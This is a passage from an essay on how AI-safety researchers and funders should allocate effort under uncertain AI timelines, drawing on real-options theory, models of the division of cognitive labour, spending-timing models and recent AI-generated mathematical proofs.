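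In the second example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today. Next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Building today gains 20 cents. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gains an average of 60 cents (0.5 × $1.20), so the firm should wait even though the project is already profitable.

Pindyck calculates that without uncertainty, a firm should go ahead with a project worth 10 if the expected cost is below 8.9. Very high technical uncertainty, with a standard deviation as large as the expected cost, raises that limit to 13.8. Input costs that swing by 50% a year lower it to 2.3. He thinks input costs matter more for most large industrial projects, with research and development the likely exception.

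Whether a slow line of research is sound is the technical uncertainty. Someone has to attempt a theory of trust between AI systems to find out whether it can work, since forecasts won't show that, and this is a reason to continue. (Other groups, or AI systems, might settle the question while the team waits, but a neglected field can't count on that.) The date of the deadline is the other kind of uncertainty. METR and the forecasters will publish their next findings whether or not anyone works on tiling, so there is reason to wait for them before committing more years.

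Waiting is worse for a research team than for Pindyck's firm, which can still build the same project next year. If a deadline had probability h of arriving during the year and making the project worthless, waiting in his second example would be worth only 60 × (1 − h) cents, and building at once would be better when h exceeded two thirds. That threshold is high, but his firm finishes as soon as it pays, while a slow line still has years of work left after a pause. A one-year pause multiplies the line's chance of finishing by e^(−δ), which reduces that chance by 6% when the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years and by 28% when it is 3.

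The two kinds of uncertainty also affect each other, because the work is useful only if the theory is sound and the deadline is far enough away. Keeping six people at work before the deadline is clearer would be wasteful, but so would learning nothing about the theory in the meantime. One or two people can reduce the technical uncertainty by trying the step most likely to show that the theory fails, while the forecasts develop.

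Pindyck's nuclear example shows how much the decision to stop depends on being able to restart. At the end of 1982, American utilities expected to pay about $1,435 on average for a kilowatt of nuclear capacity worth about $2,000, but regulations kept changing unpredictably. At the upper end of Pindyck's estimates of that uncertainty, a utility should have built only if the expected cost was below about $870 to $890 per kilowatt, and should have stopped work even on plants that were 40% complete. But he assumes that stopping is free and that construction can resume later. That might be roughly true of a half-built plant, but it isn't true of a research team whose members have left, so his result can't be applied to the decision to disband one.

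### Hold or drop: a worked example

Suppose a team thinks there is a 40% chance that the deadline is far rather than near, and will find out in a year. One unit of value is the quick work that two researchers do in a year. The line is worth 10 units if the deadline is far and nothing if it is near, after subtracting the quick work that people would later give up to finish it. Keeping the team together for that year means giving up 1 unit. Letting it disperse means giving up nothing now, but rebuilding it would take R units.

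- Holding is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.
- Dropping is worth 0.4 × (10 − R), since the team would rebuild only if the deadline proved to be far.

Holding is better than dropping when R is more than 2.5. The team spends 1 for certain to avoid a 40% chance of having to spend R on rebuilding the team, which is an expected 0.4R. This comparison applies for R up to 10. Above that, nobody would rebuild the team, so dropping is worth nothing and holding is worth 3, however high R goes.

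As long as the line would be worth rebuilding, its exact value doesn't affect the choice between suspending and ending it. Two colleagues who agree on R and the chance of a distant deadline can agree on what to do this year, even if one values the theory at 10 and the other at 50.

Now suppose the deadline has probability h of arriving within the year, and the 40% applies only if it doesn't. The deadline may then arrive before the team can use what holding preserves, so R has to exceed 2.5/(1 − h). If h is 20%, the team should hold only if rebuilding would cost more than 3.1. If h is 50%, the threshold rises to 5. Above 75%, holding isn't worthwhile even if the team could never be rebuilt.

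This risk is easy to count twice. If 40% is the team's current estimate of the chance that the deadline is far away, it already includes the risk of an early deadline, and the answer stays at 2.5.

### Skeleton teams and archives

A team that suspends a line can keep a few people on it or archive the work to make restarting easier. Suppose the team has six members and rebuilding it from nothing would take 12 person-years. Keeping two people on for a year would use 2 person-years, and bringing back the rest would then take only 2 more. Alternatively, one person could spend about seven months on an archive that cuts the rebuilding time to 8 person-years. Continuing with all six would use 6 person-years this year, but if the deadline is far, that work would save 6 person-years later. These numbers are invented, and a team would need to substitute its own.

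| Choice | What it keeps open | Value at a 40% chance of a far deadline | Best if that chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full continuation | Carrying on at once, a year further ahead | 2.2 | Above 50% |
| Skeleton team | A restart led by people who know the work | 2.6 | 23–50% |
| Documented archive | A slow restart by newcomers | 2.1 | 15–23% |
| Closure | A restart from the published papers | 1.6 | Below 15% |

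If there is also a 50% chance that the deadline arrives during the year, the 40% falls to 20% and archiving the line becomes better than keeping a skeleton team. The table doesn't count what the team might learn about whether the line is sound. Including that would strengthen the case for full continuation. It would also strengthen the case for a skeleton team if two people can attempt the decisive step, as they often can in serial work, where extra people don't add much speed.

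The US Navy faced a choice like this in the 2000s, when for the first time it had no new nuclear submarine design under way. It asked the research organisation RAND whether the shipyards should keep more designers than they had work for, or let the teams shrink and rebuild them later. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) found keeping the extra designers was cheaper. RAND estimated that a 15-year design effort would take about three years longer if Electric Boat, one of the two yards, let its team shrink. Keeping a core of about 800 people there would avoid the delay and cost 10% less overall. At the other yard, Newport News, a core of 1,050 would save 36%. About a tenth of the technical skills took ten years on the job to learn.

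The Navy could be nearly certain that it would need another submarine, whereas a team with a 40% chance of a distant deadline will probably never restart. The 10% saving at Electric Boat could easily have vanished if there had been a serious chance that nobody would order the next design. The submarine study supports the claim that rebuilding is slow and expensive more strongly than the claim that holding is usually right.

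Schank and colleagues also warn that designers without real design work lose their skills, and doubt that substitute projects would fully preserve those skills. For the same reason, a skeleton theory team needs a real research problem to work on. If two logicians spend the year maintaining a website and answering emails, the organisation is paying to keep the option of restarting the research while they become less able to do it.

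The study's preferred option was to start the next design early and stretch it over 20 years, which would keep the designers busy and cost less than a 15-year effort with a core of idle staff. For research, that would mean a smaller team working for longer. This suits a serial line with a distant deadline, but every extra year adds to the risk that the deadline will arrive before the work is finished. A line with only one researcher can't be cut to a skeleton staff, though that person can work on it part-time.

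An archive takes little effort to write, but people tend to overrate their own. It should include the failed definitions and why they failed, the conjectures in order of promise, and the argument for which step to take next. The team can test it by asking a capable outsider to reconstruct a recent result from the archive alone, while its members are still around to fill the gaps. The archive may also be useful to AI systems that take up the work later.

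### When "keeping options open" is only an excuse

People can defend almost any delay as keeping options open. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that splitting an investment into stages doesn't create an option by itself. The flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project, so a firm that never abandons anything is only spreading its payments over time.

Abandoning a line of research is difficult because, as Feyerabend argued, a stalled project might always recover. Researchers who miss a milestone can propose another approach or another use for the result. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for closure but kept reprieving.

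Suspending a slow line therefore has option value only if four things are true:

1. The team expects specific news during the pause that could change its decision.
2. If the news is good, there will be time to restart, finish and apply the work.
3. The pause costs less than the chance of restarting multiplied by the rebuilding cost it saves.
4. If the news is bad, someone will close the line.

The first condition fails if the forecast will be just as uncertain a year from now. The team would then have given up 1 only to face the same choice again. Forecasts moved so much in 2026 that more news seems likely, but it probably won't show as clearly as in the example whether the deadline is far or near.

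The second condition is stricter than it looks, because a longer line needs better news to justify restarting it. If the mean wait until the deadline is 5 years instead of 3, the chance of finishing five two-year steps rises from 8% to only 19%. A team with one step left would have much more reason to restart.

The fourth condition is the easiest to promise and to break. In the table, the skeleton team is worth 1 more than closure. If the organisation keeps the two researchers on even after bad news, which has a 60% chance, each extra year lowers the team's average value by 0.6, so two extra years wipe out the advantage.

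A suspended line needs a written stopping rule as much as an active one does. For example, the organisation could write down now that it will rehire in December 2027 if an agreed forecaster's median estimate for the point of no return is later than 2040, and close the line otherwise. An extension should need its own date and cost, and a new reason other than "we might still learn something".

Adner and Levinthal point out that a firm with strict rules for closing projects may waste discoveries that its failed projects made. A failed theory of trust, for example, might still contain a lemma that helps with the shutdown problem. But two researchers don't have to stay employed to preserve that lemma, as long as they write it up before they leave.

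## How should a field divide its effort across possible deadlines?

One team can do little more than continue or abandon its line of research, but a field of a hundred researchers can prepare for a near deadline and a far one at the same time, without first agreeing on a date. Its members have to decide how many people should work as if there were little time and how many as if there were plenty.

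### The allocation rule

The value of having one more person prepare for a scenario is the scenario's probability, times the value of success in it, times how much that person raises the chance of success. The field should move people from scenarios where this product is smaller to scenarios where it is larger, until it is equal across all of them. If scenario i has probability qᵢ, success in it is worth wᵢ, and xᵢ people working on it have a chance f(xᵢ) of success, then the field should make qᵢwᵢf′(xᵢ) equal across scenarios.

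Suppose that quick work is useful only if the deadline is near, that slow work is useful only if it is far, and that success is worth the same in both cases. Suppose too that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the people on a kind of work adds the same amount of value. The value of adding one more person is then inversely proportional to the number already doing that work, and under the rule the share of people on each kind of work should equal the probability of its scenario. If the chance of a near deadline rises from 30% to 70%, the number of the 100 researchers who should do slow work falls from 70 to 30.

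Someone whose credence in a near deadline rises from 30% to 70% should therefore want 40 of the 70 slow researchers to move and the other 30 to stay. As people leave slow work, each remaining researcher adds more, which eventually makes up for the lower probability of a distant deadline.

If effort changes the outcome twice as much in the near scenario, that scenario's probability counts double. A near scenario with a 30% chance then gets 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, of the people instead of 30%.

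The result depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If every additional person adds as much as the first, the whole field should work on the likelier scenario, and a change in the forecast from 49% to 51% should move all 100 people. Real returns lie somewhere between the extremes:

| What doubling the people adds | Slow share, 30% chance of a near deadline | Slow share, 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
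| The same fixed amount each time (logarithmic) | 70% | 30% |
| 23% more output | 77% | 23% |
| 41% more output | 84% | 16% |
| 87% more output | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 100% more output (constant returns) | 100% | 0% |

The logarithmic case also assigns too much effort to unlikely scenarios, because it makes the first hour of any kind of work infinitely valuable. If ten people's worth of useful work on each scenario already exists, the share of effort going to slow research at a 70% chance of a near deadline falls from 30% to 26%. That share reaches zero once the chance of a far deadline drops below about 8%.

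These shares are for the whole field, so a funder shouldn't copy them in its own grants. Suppose a funder puts the chance of a near deadline at 70%, but 85 of the field's 100 researchers are already on quick projects. If it can pay for ten more people, it should put all ten on slow work, even though it thinks a near deadline is more likely.

### How fast to spend

Funders face a version of this problem when they decide how much money to save for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research, which builds the ability to make AGI safe given full control over it, and some on gaining influence over the people who build AGI. The rest earns interest.

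The model treats research and influence as stocks that build up with spending and decay over time. Together they determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases. It stays low while the world is unprepared, then rises steeply, and levels off near certainty. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model averages the chance of success over a forecast of arrival dates.

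Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three medians and three levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty mainly by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022: 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year until 2030.

| | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
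| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–7% |

Funders were then spending an estimated 3% a year at most. A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve, since a small effort at its flat bottom achieves little. With decades to go, a funder does better to save until it can afford an effort large enough to get past the flat part, but with eight years to go it has no reason to save.

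Rushing research is inefficient because spending has diminishing returns. In the model, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year, so spreading a fixed sum over two years produces 62% more than spending it all in one.

The model can also include a warning shortly before AGI, after which the funder knows the date. A six-month warning, during which the funder spends a tenth of the remaining money, raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and a one-year warning, with a fifth spent, raised it by 56%. But Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling the budget after the warning adds only about 3.5% to the rate of progress, because by then a few people with access to the systems do most of the useful work. In the model, doubling the research that exists beforehand makes those people 23% more productive. If that is roughly right, money saved for the final months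 is a poor substitute for theory already worked out.

The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of the model's roughly 40 inputs, and sometimes no more than that. More than half of the wealth that he and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Their nearest median date was eight years away, while some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in about a year. When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year.

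The model's structure has lasted better, especially the idea that different kinds of work lose value at different speeds. In the model, influence loses half its value in 2.8 years because companies rise and fall. Research as a whole loses about 3% a year, but Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Theory that doesn't depend on the design of current systems should keep its value longer. This favours theory when the deadline is far off, but the hundred-person example leaves it out.

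Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a simpler model and got much lower spending rates. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on research, without knowing how much research is needed for safety or when AGI will arrive. If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that.

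The gap between 5% and 35% comes partly from what the funder wants. Dickens's funder values any money left over after AGI arrives safely, so it holds some back. In an earlier draft, the funder cared only about survival and spent much faster, in some conditions spending everything it had. A funder with no other use for its money after AGI should give more weight to the earlier draft. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which removes the main reason to start slow work early.

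Neither model fits researchers as well as it fits money. As Dickens points out in reply to a commenter, nobody can save labour for later. A logician who takes 2027 off can't do two years' work in 2028. People can only convert their time into something that lasts, such as a proof, a skill or a recruit.

### What better forecasts are worth

A field could also put some of its people on forecasting. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) examines what that might be worth by comparing two AGI forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. Cook estimated how much a funder gains by adjusting its spending when it goes from being nearly certain of one forecast to being nearly certain of the other. In his summary, he reports a gain of 40% for a move to the nearer date and 20% for a move to the later one. But when he discusses his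 graphs, he says the opposite, that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in a near date. Because of this contradiction, the sizes of the gains are more useful than their directions.

He also found that a shift in credence of less than ten percentage points changes almost nothing. The allocation rule explains why. If the field of 100 people with logarithmic returns divides them for a 30% chance of a near deadline, it does as well as a correctly divided field of 98 when the best-informed estimate is 40%, but only as well as one of 71 when that estimate is 70%.

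Researchers therefore gain little from arguing over whether the chance is 35% or 40%, but checking for errors as large as the one METR's report exposed is worthwhile. The penalty also grows if returns diminish more slowly, because the best division is then more uneven.

### Work that makes later work easier

In his 2014 essay, Ord gave nearsightedness as a reason to put off specific research, but he also named three kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Course setting is finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement is anything that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable, like a degree or better management. Growth is using resources to get more of them, by investing money or recruiting people who then recruit others. Ord thought an early hour spent on recruitment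 could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

All three need time to pay off, so a nearer deadline weakens them. Waiting for resources to grow is worthwhile only if their growth rate, g, exceeds the deadline hazard, δ. Resources used after t years are worth e^((g − δ)t) times as much on average as resources used today, because they will have grown but help only if the deadline hasn't arrived. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community, which pays for much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Any rate in that range justifies investing in growth if the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years (δ = 7%), but none does if it is 3 years (δ = 33%).

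Diminishing returns weaken the case for cutting growth work when the deadline is near, since a field that stopped all growth would soon have more money than it could use well. Still, few of the field's decisions depend as much on the forecast as how much to spend on growth. A programme that recruits undergraduates was an excellent use of money under the forecasts of 2014, but someone who now expects a deadline in three years should rank it below most quick projects.

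Early research can also help the field grow. Ord accepted that the field needed some of it to learn which risks were credible and to attract serious academics. One of his readers added that a movement needs something to build around, and that talking about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it. If the deadline is far off, a small program of slow theoretical research can be partly justified by training the people who would expand it.

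### Why one person can bet on one date

A field can put 30% of its effort into slow work by having 30% of its researchers do it full time, rather than having everyone spend 30% of the week on it. Serial work suits people who give it their full attention, so 30 full-time theorists would get much further than 100 part-time ones. Each of those theorists is betting on a far deadline and may be wrong. But if everyone chose their work based on which deadline was more likely, they would all prepare for the same one.

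*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) studies how a field should divide its effort, using a story about chemists who want the structure of a very important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than model-building, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

In his first version, n people on a method find the answer with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. With N people in total, and at most one method able to succeed, the number who should use the better method is

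n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.5, and with unlimited staff X-rays would have a 60% chance of success and model-building 20%. By the formula, the best split is 11 people on X-rays and 9 on models, which gives the community an 80% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 20 use X-rays. Moving just one of those 20 to models would add about 8 percentage points, because the twentieth person on X-rays contributes almost nothing. But a chemist who considers only which method is more likely to succeed will always choose X-rays.

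Small communities are different. In this example, three chemists or fewer should all use X-rays. Kitcher also looked at methods that make little progress until they have a critical mass of people. If the community is too small to give one method everything it needs, he found that it should put everyone on the more promising one. A slow line that needs six people to get anywhere shouldn't get two just so that the field can call itself diversified. This is an exception to the rule of equal marginal values, which assumes that each extra person adds less than the one before. (A team that has suspended its line is in a different position, because its two remaining people are there to make a restart cheaper.)

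Kitcher's most surprising result is that scientists' desire for personal credit can help a field divide its effort well. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has a 3% chance. A chemist who switches to models would have an 8% chance, so people switch until 16 are using X-rays and 4 are using models. The community's chance of success is then 77%, close to the best possible. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly argues that science gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first because this spreads effort across research programmes in a way that benefits society.

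It is doubtful how far this carries over to real science. On the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* project page, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of these models and got qualitatively different behaviour. Slow alignment theory has the further problem that the prize for finishing it may be ten years away, and there is no prize if the deadline comes first. Researchers who want recognition have much better odds with quick projects, so slow work will probably be short of people unless funders deliberately correct for this.

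Stubbornness may help a field divide its effort. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, and almost everyone dropped the idea of continental drift. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it. Researchers who start a line of work and stay with it past the stopping rule's cutoff may still be useful to the field in the same way, as long as there are few of them and nobody else is doing the same work.

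Disagreement can also last too long. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Kevin Zollman argues that scientists should hold different views long enough to give each theory a fair trial, and then converge. He found that either limiting the information they share or starting them with extreme beliefs preserves variety, but that doing both makes the disagreement too stable. His historical example was stomach ulcer research, where a large, misleading study from 1954 supposedly led everyone to abandon the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined papers from the decade before that study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. They doubt that history has many clear cases in which too much communication caused the harm. This weakens any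 advice to keep alignment researchers apart, but it doesn't affect Kitcher's argument, which doesn't depend on poor communication.

A field that knows how to divide its effort still has to get researchers into the right projects. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses that moving scientists from one method to another is hard in practice, and concludes that training and recruitment matter more. Relying on training and recruitment works when forecasts change slowly. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers do slow work and their target share drops to 30%. If 10% of each group leaves every year and 30 newcomers a year all join quick projects, the slow share takes between three and four years to reach the target. That is too late if the mean wait until the deadline is 3 years, so some existing researchers have to switch.

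The people who switch should be those who would lose least by switching. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people with identical forecasts should still prepare for different dates. Someone inside a leading AI company can affect what happens next year, whereas a high-school student can't do much before the 2030s and should plan for a deadline late enough for their work to make a difference. In August 2026, Ord told Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he rejects blanket advice to take only projects that produce results within a year or two. He prefers people to specialise within a balanced portfolio.

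### Whether near or far deadlines deserve extra weight

The rule for dividing effort depends on both the probability of each scenario and how much the field's effort can change the outcome if that scenario happens. Forethought calls the second factor leverage.

The main argument for giving near deadlines extra weight is their urgency. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, few people will have had the chance to help, so each person's work counts for more. Those people also know which companies, techniques and politicians matter, so they can direct their work at them. Delaney adds that switching from plans for a near deadline to plans for a distant one is easier than the reverse, because a later deadline leaves time to change course.

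As Delaney partly acknowledges, that last argument fails for serial work, because nobody can rush through ten years of dependent steps after discovering that there was time for them. The argument from numbers is also weaker here than usual. If the deadline is far off, many more people will eventually work on AI safety, which normally makes today's effort less important, but latecomers can't make up for missed serial steps.

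The main argument for giving weight to far deadlines is that more can be done before them, because researchers have longer to build on each other's results and institutions have longer to adopt them. There may also be few people preparing for a far deadline. If most of the field responds to the November forecasts by moving to quick projects, then by the allocation rule, the next person will contribute more by doing slow work. Almost nobody was working on tiling even before those forecasts.

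People who disagree about how likely disaster is can draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually early deadlines and want to work on those. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain without much more preparation may give up on the early deadlines and work on the late ones. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this second strategy is only occasionally right for a funder who expects AGI soon. It requires that the chance of success be very low now but rise steeply after an amount of preparation that is achievable within a few decades. Agent foundations researchers who believe that only a deep theory will work are in effect claiming that these conditions hold, and they need to support that claim separately.

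At Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoids an AI takeover, depending on when AI fully automates AI research. Both rated 2035 above 2027, Taylor by 29% and MacAskill by 54%, mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Both rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They warn that they could easily have rated 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day.

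On these estimates, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth about 1.4 times as much as preventing one in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, a person should prepare for 2027 if they can reduce the risk at least 1.4 times as much for that date as for 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year, so Forethought advises them to concentrate on dates around 2035.

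The same forecast can then justify different divisions. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a near deadline and returns are logarithmic. Researchers who can reduce the risk twice as much in the near scenario should give that scenario about 38% of their effort. A funder who can reduce the risk equally in both scenarios should give the near one about 23%. This advice is hard to apply to slow theory, because researchers do the work but it produces results on the funder's timescale. A theorist without useful skills for a quick project should follow the funder's reasoning.

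Mowshowitz's standard for a plan is that it should hold up whether or not 2027 proves decisive. The field should apply this standard to its work as a whole. A theory of trust between AI systems would fail it if 2027 is decisive, and a test of whether current models resist being switched off may fail it if 2027 isn't decisive and the models of 2035 work differently. A field that pursues both projects can meet the standard. If it judged each project separately, it would drop most of its best ideas and keep the ones that are mediocre in every scenario.

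The test is hard to pass, even for a whole field. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that we need more time.

### Buying time

The division of effort described so far takes the deadline as given, but some of the same people could instead try to delay it by arguing for laws, agreements between companies to slow down, or a pause. In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

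Work to delay the deadline competes with slow research for people and money, but each also makes the other more valuable. If campaigners halve the deadline hazard from 1/3 to 1/6, the five-step line's chance of finishing rises from 8% to 24%, while the quick project's rises only from 75% to 86%. Even a 10% cut in the hazard raises the slow line's chance by about a fifth, from 7.8% to 9.5%, but raises the quick project's by less than 3%.

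Three extra years before the deadline are worth much more if people use them to finish work that couldn't have been ready sooner. A field that moved everyone from theory to campaigning for a delay might win those years but have much less useful work to do in them.

Speeding up a line of research would help that line just as much as lowering the hazard, but a lower hazard helps every line at once. Suppose a field has eleven equally good slow lines, each with a mean wait of 3 years. If the people on one line switch to policy work, the field loses an eleventh of its expected slow results. The other ten lines make up the loss if the switch cuts the hazard by about 5%. With a hundred other lines, a cut of 0.5% would be enough.

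A handful of logicians would probably reduce the hazard by less than 5%, and a field with only two or three slow lines of research would need a far larger reduction to justify the switch. So the argument mostly favours working on delay where the people switching are good at policy, or where many other projects, including quick ones, would benefit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent foundations began, made this kind of switch when it turned to policy.

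Cook and Corlouer left delay out of their model because they expected funders to have too little power over near deadlines for delay to matter. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but it needs revisiting now that Mowshowitz treats joint action by companies or governments as a real possibility. Even a small chance of success can be worth pursuing. A campaign with a one in ten chance of halving the hazard raises the slow line's average chance of finishing from 7.8% to 9.4%, about as much as a guaranteed 10% cut in the hazard.

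Delay has drawbacks. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that delaying the automation of AI research from 2027 to 2035 would raise the chance of a good future, but delaying it further, to 2045, would lower that chance again. A pause in one country could also give the lead to a less careful developer, and the hazard might then hardly fall. Before counting on more time, a team should ask whether a proposed delay would apply to everyone who could bring about the deadline.

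## Does slow research still pay if AI systems can finish it?

Most of the calculations so far assume that people have to finish a slow line of research themselves. Vladimir Nesov disputes this in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that even unfinished research adds to the directions people could later hand to AI researchers. The better people understand a line, the more precisely they can tell an AI what to work on, and the less they have to leave to its judgement. Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to work on theory that humans alone would need decades to make practical, even for someone who thinks the deadline is probably close. He has agent foundations in mind more than work on interpreting or controlling current models, which may be useful soon anyway.

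Handing unfinished research to AI systems only helps if they become able to do the theory with enough time left before the deadline. Someone also has to direct them to this line of research and pay for the computing power. People have to be able to trust the results, and the notes researchers hand over have to help the AI more than they mislead it.

### What AI has proved

In 2026, AI settled many of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 1 August, Willison (2026) described ten proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model, each costing under $2,000. None of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. On 23 November, three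 days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Researchers had regarded the VP versus VNP problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is the most instructive case for Nesov's argument. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. The chance that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the data. In 2009 they conjectured that, for every such polynomial that is not nearly constant, at least one bit substantially influences its value.

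They also proved that if the missing statement were true, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until the polynomial was nearly constant. It would then know the quantum computer's answer for most inputs, without needing exponentially more reads than the quantum computer. So 17 years before anyone could prove the statement, people had worked out exactly why it mattered.

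*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes a proof by the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. The proof builds on ideas that several mathematicians had published earlier. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the full proof and wrote an explanation for other experts. Aaronson calls the explanation beautiful-looking in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). Earlier human research had produced a precise question, a reason to care about the answer, some useful techniques and a few readers who could understand the result.

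A team can't assume that an AI system would solve its own problem in three days. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had failed to solve. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release didn't include his conjecture, and wondered whether the company had tried it and found it harder than the rest.

AI has also begun to advance alignment theory, though on a smaller scale. Resolution, a nonprofit formerly called Sequent, uses AI agents for theoretical and experimental alignment research. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that its agents wrote a Lean proof of resolution of singularities, a known theorem in geometry. Singular learning theory, which studies how the mathematical shape of a training problem affects what a model learns, depends on this theorem. A researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan that broke the existing proof into small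 steps. A coordinating agent then carried out the plan in about a week, for an estimated $135,000.

Resolution has since used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory. These extensions are the advance, since the original theorem was already known. The project still supports Nesov's argument, because the agents could follow a literature that people had already worked out in detail. Agent foundations has no comparable literature yet.

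### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the definitions mean what people want them to mean. Demski and colleagues' theorem about agents that choose one action at a time could pass in Lean with its "unjustifiable" assumption in place, because Lean accepts whatever assumptions a theorem declares. And if someone defines a trustworthy agent by conditions that no agent can meet, then "every trustworthy agent keeps its values" has a valid proof, even though it describes no agent that engineers could build.

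Misunderstandings about what a proof shows are already common. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, found that many results in OpenAI's October release had written and Lean versions that differed in subtle or significant ways. On 6 December, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, posted 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender, with explanations that a language model had written from the code. The code compiled, but Bhatt and Kollár don't guarantee that the explanations describe it correctly. An engineer who relied on a theorem about trust would be relying on its explanation.

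AI can invent definitions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she said that OpenAI's proof depends on a bizarre new code unlike the ones researchers had used, "some alien craziness". But people had already stated the goal that the code served, so a checker could be used to test whether it worked. In agent foundations, researchers are often still looking for the goal to state. According to a roundup from Anthropic (2026), the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, think most modern research is about finding the question. AI may become good at that too, but people would have to judge its answers without a checker.

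Faster proofs can speed up a slow line of research only so much if finding the right statement to prove still takes as long. Suppose each two-year step consists of a year spent finding the statement and a year spent proving it. If AI makes only the proving 20 times as fast, the step still takes about 1.05 years. With a mean wait of 3 years until the deadline, the chance of finishing all five steps rises from 8% to 22%. Instant proofs would raise it only to 24%.

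### How much work a short window could hold

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a reason to expect AI to become useful for research some time before the deadline. He thinks AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. Someone will therefore probably have AI that can do this research for at least a while before the deadline. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is more optimistic. He considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. Neither argument shows how long this period will last.

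If AI makes research m times as fast during a window of w years before the deadline, the work done in that window is equivalent to m × w years of human work. A speed-up of 20 times for six months is equivalent to 10 years, the average time needed to finish all five steps of the research. A team that had finished none of the steps would then have a 56% chance of having all five completed in the window.

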